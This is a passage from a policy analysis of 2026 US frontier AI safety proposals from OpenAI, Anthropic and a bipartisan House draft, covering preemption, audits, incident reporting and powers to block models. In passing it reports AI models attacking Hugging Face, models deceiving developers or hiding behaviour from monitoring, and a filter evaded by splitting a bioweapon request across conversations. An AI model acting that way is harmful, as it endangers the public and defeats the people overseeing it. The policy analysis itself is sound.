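Six weeks after the blueprint, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) explained reverse federalism without explicitly asking Congress for preemption. Lehane still wanted "a single national frontier safety regime". Until Congress created one, he thought states could produce a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirrored one another.

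For state laws, he reduced the seven elements to three: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He included weight security and whistleblower protection only in his description of a federal law. He suggested that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, and warned that this "policy creep" would lead to conflicting laws and divert money from safety. He also warned against "mission creep", in which states manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

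If every state followed this advice, developers would get much of what a federal ceiling would give them, because no state would require more than the others. States could still pass stricter laws if the agreed rules turned out to be too weak.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An AI executive he interviewed thought the new requirements might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom.

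In September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would impose registration and independence rules on AI auditors. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred federal technical assessments, but he wanted states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

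This is hard to reconcile with the warning about policy creep, although it fits the blueprint if California's stricter rules last only until Congress passes its own law. If Congress adopted the blueprint's preemption sentence without the monitoring requirement, that sentence could override the rule OpenAI had asked California to adopt. By November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI was preparing to press Congress for mandatory safeguards that it called "speed limits".

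### Definitions, methods and timing

Khan thought the blueprint's duties formed a sequence, although they looked like a list, because the most important ones depended on definitions, tests and institutions that did not yet exist. OpenAI's phased approach partly addresses this criticism.

Khan noted that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the evaluations and whistleblower protection depend on it, and never specifies what makes a safety incident "critical". She compared this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Companies would need to know what to report from the first day, even if CAISI developed slowly. Congress could draw on the state frontier laws, which already define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents and which OpenAI wants as the foundation of the federal law. Recursive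 self-improvement would be harder to define, because those laws offer no definition that Congress could borrow.

Khan's point about measurement is stronger. There are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop them with help from the developers. It makes sense to delay CAISI's own evaluations until the agency is ready. But companies would have to evaluate the same risks without that delay, so at first each would use its own tests. Readers could learn something from the results but could not easily compare companies.

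The developers would also help write the tests they would later have to pass. Khan accepted that CAISI needs their expertise, but wanted it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself. She noted that CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it evaluates, and that the blueprint includes no conflict-of-interest rules for those recruits.

Her most serious warning was that Congress might preempt state laws years before the federal system worked. Under OpenAI's proposal, preemption would begin only when the federal framework is "in place", which could mean the day the president signs the law or the day CAISI can carry out its duties. The blueprint phases in CAISI's responsibilities but not preemption.

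The danger is smaller for some duties than for others. Khan herself considered transparency the easiest requirement to introduce, because companies already publish frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates. If federal disclosure started the day SB 53's disclosure rules ended, the public would lose little. None of the three state laws requires a government evaluation before release, so a slow start at CAISI would not remove an existing evaluation requirement.

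Audits are more exposed because a federal law could displace the Illinois requirement before CAISI had written the common standards that OpenAI wants auditors to use. Incident reporting could also lapse if a federal agency spent years deciding which incidents count as critical. Congress could avoid both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect. But the preemption sentence could still bar a state from passing a law to address a new danger in the meantime.

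## Anthropic's June 2026 framework and Amodei's November outline

On June 10, 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. The company kept the disclosure duties from its 2025 outline and added outside evaluators, security rules and a government power to stop dangerous models, which OpenAI had left out. In November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to go further and regulate how companies train models and use them internally. Anthropic's position on state laws also shifted over these months, and a draft bill that leaked in October would have restricted the states more than the June framework.

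### Why disclosure was no longer enough

When Anthropic announced the framework, it cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same ability can help defenders repair a hospital's network or help attackers break into it. The hospital could learn from a system card that such a model existed, but publishing the card would not prevent attackers from getting access to the model.

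Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this at greater length in an essay with the same title as the announcement. In 2023 and 2024, he recalled, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might well have missed the important ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. If the company fixed requirements in advance, he wrote, those that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of its compliance work. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy, so Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure.

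By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He wanted Congress to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with mandatory technical testing and the power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He thought later models might need controls closer to those on nuclear material, but did not yet propose any.

Amodei's case is strongest for cyberattacks, where Mythos Preview had already demonstrated its capabilities. He thought biological risks might follow soon but cited no comparable demonstration. There are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control. In 2024, he had favored waiting because of this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic partly conceded that it remained, saying it was more confident in some parts of the framework than in others.

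### What the framework adds

The framework is still an outline for legislators, but Anthropic (2026) supplied many of the figures that were missing in 2025.

| Subject | What the June 2026 framework would require |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
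| Risks covered | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three |
| Public documents | A safety framework, system cards, and a risk report at least every six months |
| Incident reports | To a government agency within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | At least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment |
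| Security | Protection of model weights and training systems against outsiders and insiders; regular penetration tests; details to the agency on request |
| Penalties | Civil fines that rise with repeated violations and with global annual revenue |

The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state frontier laws, so the framework could cover models trained with less computing power. As with Anthropic's 2025 example thresholds, the spending test could cover a laboratory with no sales. Only revenue from AI counts, so a carmaker with $50 billion in sales that trained a very large model for its own factories might have full duties under SB 53 but none under the framework.

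Anthropic's list of dangers now includes cyberattacks, which its 2025 definition did not list as a separate category. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear on the list.

The main new document is the risk report, which would cover every model the company offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. For each danger, the company would explain which threats it is tracking, what its models can do and how much risk remains after its safeguards. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who has seen everything. The 2025 outline had no such protection against selective disclosure.

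The duty to publish system cards is narrower than before. It applies only when a developer makes a model generally available and the model either is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards. A model offered only to selected customers would need no card but would appear in the next risk report, which might be six months away.

Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require. But a loss of control would be reportable only if it killed or injured someone. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls.

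The evaluator would do more than the auditor in Illinois or in OpenAI's blueprint, who mainly checks whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic's evaluator would use the models, read the unredacted reports, question the company and publish its own view of how dangerous the models are. It could also criticise the company's redactions or its conduct during the review. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This is optional, and without it developers would choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evaluation industry is not yet mature, so finding enough qualified people within six months could be difficult.

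Anthropic did not specify what percentage of revenue the fines would be. Even a 1% fine on $10 billion in revenue would be $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The framework also omits the 2025 outline's 30-day cure period.

In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asks governments to prepare for biological attacks and cyberattacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing old software.

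### Blocking a dangerous model

Anthropic left legislators to decide how strong the blocking power should be, and offered provisions that they could combine. In its basic design, a government agency reviews the developer's reports and the outside evaluations. It can act if it finds one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
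2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict the use of models already on the market.

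Anthropic worried that officials might abuse this power and suggested limits on it. Legislators could make the agency sue in court instead of issuing orders itself. They could also let it respond only to the four violations, and not to its own assessment of risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could ask a court for a fast review. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

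Suppose Congress enacts the design with all these limits, and the hypothetical Harbor AI releases a model after rating its biological risk as low. Two months later, an independent evaluator finds that Harbor's filter fails when a user splits a request for help with a dangerous virus across several conversations. The evaluator publishes a review concluding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with the filter on.

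This is the fourth violation. Harbor disagrees with the evaluator, but the framework appears to let the agency rely on the findings of either Harbor or the evaluator. The agency sues, asking the court to fine Harbor and bar it from releasing its next model until it repairs the filter. The current model stays on the market unless the agency can show that the case is extreme or that a catastrophe is imminent. Harbor may still have to pay the fine after it repairs the filter.

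By then, the public has been using a dangerous model for at least two months. The framework only requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly", although Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests that someone would check a model before release. A legislature that wanted a check before every release would have to add that requirement.

The outcome also depends heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator had missed the flaw and a government scientist had found it, the agency could not have acted on the scientist's warning without showing that the evaluator lacked skill, independence, time or access. This requirement protects companies from hostile officials but could force the government to ignore a correct warning. It also makes random assignment of evaluators more important, because a developer that picks its own evaluator chooses whose findings could start a case against it.

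### The preemption clause

Anthropic's 2025 outline did not address state law. In the 2026 framework, Anthropic asks Congress not to preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". A law limited to disclosure would not meet this standard. OpenAI's blueprint would not meet it either, because under the blueprint CAISI could not stop a release.

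The test is harder to apply to a law with some blocking power, since Anthropic offered several versions of that power. A company could argue that a law requiring the agency to go to court is strong enough, while a state might reply that the agency must be able to issue orders itself. The test also compares federal law with Anthropic's framework, not state laws. A federal law with the framework's 15-day deadline for incident reports could therefore pass the test and still displace New York's 72-hour deadline.

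Even a strong federal law would override state rules only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over. Anthropic's examples are catastrophic-risk testing, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting. Courts could not infer that Congress meant to occupy the whole field and would have to resolve unclear cases in favour of the states.

OpenAI's clause is much broader because it would displace state laws aimed at the same risks. If a state required developers to maintain a way to shut down a model that escapes their control, OpenAI's wording would probably displace that rule because the rule addresses loss of control. Under Anthropic's wording, the rule would survive unless Congress had expressly taken over shutdown requirements.

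State statutory and common-law claims would also survive, and compliance with the federal rules would not by itself be a defense. If a model helped someone poison a town's water supply, residents could still sue the developer for negligence, even if it had filed every report on time.

### The October draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson telling Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. However, the bill was considerably weaker than the framework on blocking and preemption.

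The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

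In Harbor's case, the evaluator would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to the court. It might lose even if the flaw were real, because Harbor could argue that nobody was about to exploit the flaw.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The June framework had warned about this problem and suggested ratings, random assignment and pooled funding as remedies.

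The draft would have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not child safety laws and some others. It would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict frontier models than under existing law. The June framework had offered preemption only in return for a rigorous federal regime, which this draft did not provide.

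Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement discussed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful court test as protection against abuse, but agreed that it should not be so strict that the government could never use its power. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent.

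Cimino also noted that the harm threshold came from California law, but thought it was probably time to reconsider it. California uses the threshold to define the risks that companies must assess and disclose. It is much less suitable as a test for stopping a release, because officials would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent before they could act.

### The November outline

Meanwhile, Amodei's public proposals were becoming stricter. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He asked them to admit outside evaluators and called on democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of development together. He also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

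OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed the call. Their support is evidence that Anthropic's rivals were open to slowing down, but it came more than two months before Amodei proposed specific rules for legislation.

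On November 30, Amodei (2026) presented an early outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It rests on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, observed that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, which could revive AI legislation that had largely stalled.

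Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, to check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described. The government could block any training, internal use or commercial release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

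In Harbor's case, this would require the company to write a risk assessment before it started training the model. An evaluator inside the company might notice the weak filter before release, and the government could stop the training or keep the finished model off the market.

The speed limit deals with recursive self-improvement. Amodei wanted to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement or understanding, but he did not want to stop companies from using models to write code and filter data, as they already do. He proposed that a model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. If Harbor finished such a model on March 1, it could not use the model to help improve future ones until April 30 at the earliest.

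Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the waiting period but wanted a longer one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the proposed period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and wanted companies to pause AI research while governments tried to negotiate that agreement.

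Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This objection is reasonable against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against an agreement that also slowed China.

The November essay leaves more room for state law than the June clause did. Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the federal law. Anthropic's June proposal would have let Congress take over testing and reporting once federal law was strong enough, whereas Amodei's November essay would let states exceed even a strong federal law, though possibly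 not in every area.

### Internal use and the charge of regulatory capture

A law that acts only at release can do little about a model that a company never releases. The June framework left much of this gap open. Its risk reports would describe substantially riskier internal models, but its system cards cover only models in general access, and its blocking power applies to deployment. The gap matters in practice because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still unreleased.

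The November outline largely answers this concern by covering training and internal use, but the waiting period restricts only the use of a model to improve other models. Harbor could still use the new model to manage its computer network during the wait, subject to its risk assessment and the evaluators' checks. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant enough to trigger it. The agency could prevent this by measuring the total change since the last wait.

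Opponents also questioned Anthropic's motives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture with its November plan. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, but Anthropic's critics often use the term to mean that a leading company wants expensive rules to keep competitors out. The same complaint had appeared earlier in a leaked draft of Trump's 2025 executive order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, which blamed laws such as SB 53 on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

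Conservative commentators were also sceptical. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

As with the 2025 outline, the charge is weak as it applies to start-ups, because the June framework would exempt them and the November outline also targets frontier companies.

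The charge that the proposal would protect Anthropic from competition is stronger in the case of large rivals. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether the waiting period would protect that lead would depend on how Congress defined "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared a new model with the best one on the market, mainly the leading company would have to wait, and its rivals could catch up. If it compared the model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait, and the leader would probably keep its advantage.

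Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, but they do not seem to require much sacrifice. Lifland estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

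The October draft is better evidence of self-interest, though of a different kind. It was lenient towards developers and made it hard for the government to act, whereas a company trying to burden its competitors would want strict rules. Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it.

Karpf also asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The November outline would not allow this, since a government agency could extend the waiting period and stop training at any frontier company, including Anthropic.

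## The Great American AI Act discussion draft

On June 4, 2026, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was one of the first bipartisan texts in Congress to combine safety duties for frontier developers with limits on state law. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors, and it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

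Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back some form of preemption. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had long wanted closer oversight of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes her support for the bill to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them in releasing the text. The sponsors called it a discussion draft because they wanted comments before introducing a bill.

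### What developers would disclose

Section 111 copies some of its wording almost directly from SB 53 but covers fewer companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, it keeps the state laws' computing threshold but adds a minimum revenue of $50 million for any frontier developer. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would therefore have no disclosure duties under the draft. SB 53 already requires such a laboratory to publish a basic transparency report with each new model.

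Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would cover risk thresholds and assessments, the security of model weights, and decisions about internal and external deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. These developers would review the framework every year and publish material changes within 30 days. Every frontier developer would also publish a transparency report by the time it deployed a new model.

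The draft would require developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the same deadlines as California's. Its definition of an incident does not require actual harm, so a company would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. The duty would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But the draft omits the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. If a model hid dangerous behaviour from its developer's monitoring without escaping, the developer might have to tell California under current law but not CAISI under the draft.

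A violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. If Harbor released a model without running the biological weapons test it promised in its framework, and took 30 days to fix the omission, the fine could reach $30 million. An attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, though California might argue that Harbor had committed several. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the federal penalties might be weaker in some cases, because New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for later violations and none of the state laws clearly sets a daily limit.

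### Audits every six months

Under section 112, large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. CAISI would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

The auditor would check whether the company had complied with section 111 and its own framework, much as an Illinois auditor will. The federal auditor would also judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If Harbor promised a weak test and ran it as promised, it could pass the Illinois audit but fail the federal one.

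Auditors would see unredacted documents and send their reports to CAISI, which could order extra audits after an incident or a substantial change to a model. Auditors could also refer violations to the US attorney general or state attorneys general, and would have to do so if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft is much less clear about what would happen to a company that failed an audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear power to penalise one for inadequate safeguards. Harbor could open its files, receive a report that its filter against biological weapons doesn't work, and perhaps keep selling the model. CAISI might try to close this gap through its power to write rules. Bullock would rather have Congress close it in the statute,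 because courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. This should make it easier to recruit auditors, who might otherwise fear a ruinous lawsuit. But it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful, so the public would depend more on CAISI to revoke the licences of lenient auditors.

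### Protection for whistleblowers

Section 113 would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation, and legal costs.

Section 113 would not protect employees who warn about a dangerous model if no one has broken the law. Suppose a Harbor engineer learns that a model still in development can design a new pathogen, and warns the government. If Harbor has followed its framework and missed no deadline, the engineer has no violation to report. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the engineer because it covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Bullock adds that California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects people who report lawbreaking,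 so the federal section would provide little extra protection. The draft's omission of Grassley's broader protection is surprising because Obernolte sponsored a House bill with the same name, and DLA Piper lists that bill among those the draft incorporates.

### Who would enforce it

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue under the draft, and states could opt in to receive incident reports and audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, argues that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" when there are several enforcers.

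States would have limited independence in enforcing the law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. A state could still sue if the federal government ignored a violation, but it would have to stand aside once federal officials sued, even if their case was weak.

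CAISI would need many more people to license auditors and read their reports. The draft authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current budget of $15 million, and lets the agency pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the bill is "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations.

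### Which state laws would give way

Section 121 would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means a developer's work on a model before deployment, including choosing its training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. According to Insurance Journal (2026), states could not, for example, require developers to test models before release.

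States could still regulate how companies deploy, distribute and sell AI systems, and how people use them. Generally applicable laws and common-law claims, including product liability, would also survive. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that state authority over deployment and use was her red line throughout the negotiations.

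Her office sorted the affected laws into two groups. It called the three state frontier laws "federalized" because the draft would turn their main requirements into national ones that state attorneys general could help enforce. It called other laws "preempted", including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. Most of those developers would have no comparable federal duty.

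The distinction explains what would replace each law, but it has no legal effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself does not separate the two groups. California could enforce neither SB 53 nor AB 2013, and would have to sue under the federal statute instead. The softer word "federalized" was probably also useful to Trahan, since an advocacy group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. It may also have caused confusion, since the Washington Examiner wrote that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, which is on Trahan's list of federalized laws.

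Bullock thought the clause would reach well beyond the laws her office named.

| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Federalized" | Preempted |
| California AB 2013 (training data summaries) | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| California SB 942 (marking AI-generated images, audio and video) | Partly preempted | Not discussed |
| Texas TRAIGA (includes a ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material) | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
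| Colorado SB 189 (successor to its law on algorithmic discrimination) | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Not named, but rules on deployment survive | Uncertain |

His reading depends on whether a court would look at a law's wording or its practical effect. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. But in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, if Idaho wrote a rule for companies that operate chatbots and they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a rule on development.

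The opposite problem could arise with SB 53, because California might argue that its duty to report incidents involving released models regulates what happens after deployment and so survives. Trahan's office clearly did not intend that, but a court would start with the text.

The draft's federal duties apply only to frontier developers above the revenue thresholds, but its bar on state laws protects the developer of any AI model. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no sales would be freed from SB 53's disclosure duties without becoming subject to the federal ones. Trahan told Hendrix that she was still considering where to set the main revenue threshold.

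### When the three years end

Trahan assumed Congress would pass the bill in 2026, in which case the preemption would expire in December 2029. She wanted the deadline to force Congress to reconsider the policy, something it had never been required to do for Section 230.

The federal safety rules would also expire. DLA Piper reports that sections 111 and 112 would lapse after three years, and Roll Call reports that CAISI's authorities would end then too. Under Trahan's timetable, the first audit would be due by December 2027, so each company would undergo only four or five before the system ended.

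If Congress then did nothing, federal law would no longer require Harbor to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. SB 53 would probably become enforceable again if California had not repealed it. But because the draft would also have stopped states from making new rules on development, California would be applying a 2025 law to 2030 models until its legislature could update it. Dean Ball's bill avoids this problem by letting the limits on states expire while keeping the federal disclosure duties.

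A shared deadline gives both sides a reason to negotiate, because companies would want to keep the preemption and supporters of regulation would want to keep the audits. But the easiest bargain might be to renew everything unchanged, and the preemption could then last much longer than three years.

### The executive order on voluntary reviews

Two days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an order that took a different approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy, which he feared could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* (2026).

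Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models were powerful enough to join the programme. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order also required agencies to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and the government could find and fix software vulnerabilities. It ruled out using the programme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

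If Harbor volunteered a new model for testing under the order, the NSA might discover that the model could break into a power grid, but the order would not require anyone to tell the public. The order's tests also leave out biological weapons. The draft covers a wider range of dangers and would make companies publish their assessments, but its government testing is also voluntary. Under either text, Harbor could decline every government test and still release its model.

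Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory. On June 12, the Trump administration acted without such a law, using export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime, which an order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any intention of creating.

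### The reception

The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote in the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted thought it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The draft nevertheless includes two of Lieu's bills and one of Foushee's, on subjects such as research prizes and AI-assisted fraud.

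Republicans disagreed about how far to preempt state AI laws. The House had passed the ten-year moratorium the year before, so a three-year limit on state rules about development was a large concession by Obernolte and others who had wanted to stop most state AI laws. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called any federal preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had generally resisted strict requirements for companies. IAPP's *A View from DC* mentioned rumours that Obernolte had discussed the bill's priorities with the White House, but it was unclear how closely they had coordinated.

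Safety groups liked parts of the framework but opposed the preemption. Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Steinhauser supported the audits and praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought the bill did too little to justify limiting the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, went further, saying the bill would trade away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return." Haworth overlooks the audits, which no state yet requires at this frequency, and the exception for general civil rights laws. The threat to child safety laws is more plausible, given Bullock's reading of the clause.

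Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no".

Among trade groups, BSA (2026), which represents software companies, called the draft a "credible and substantive effort", and TechNet hoped it would lead to national rules that avoided a patchwork. NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to what its policy director, Patrick Hedger, called an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

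None of the leading AI developers seems to have taken a public position on the draft. It included much of what OpenAI had requested two days earlier, such as federal audits and preemption, but it did not require testing by CAISI. It probably would not have met the standard for preemption that Anthropic proposed six days later, because it gave the government no clear power to stop dangerous models.

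### The case for a national rule

In an opinion article released with the draft, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Houchin made the more familiar argument that a patchwork of state laws would help China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

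The zip code argument is weaker for public disclosure than for enforcement. Anyone in Ohio can already read a safety framework that a company posts online to comply with SB 53. But Ohio's attorney general does not receive the confidential incident reports that go to California and cannot penalise the company for breaking its framework, both of which the draft would change.

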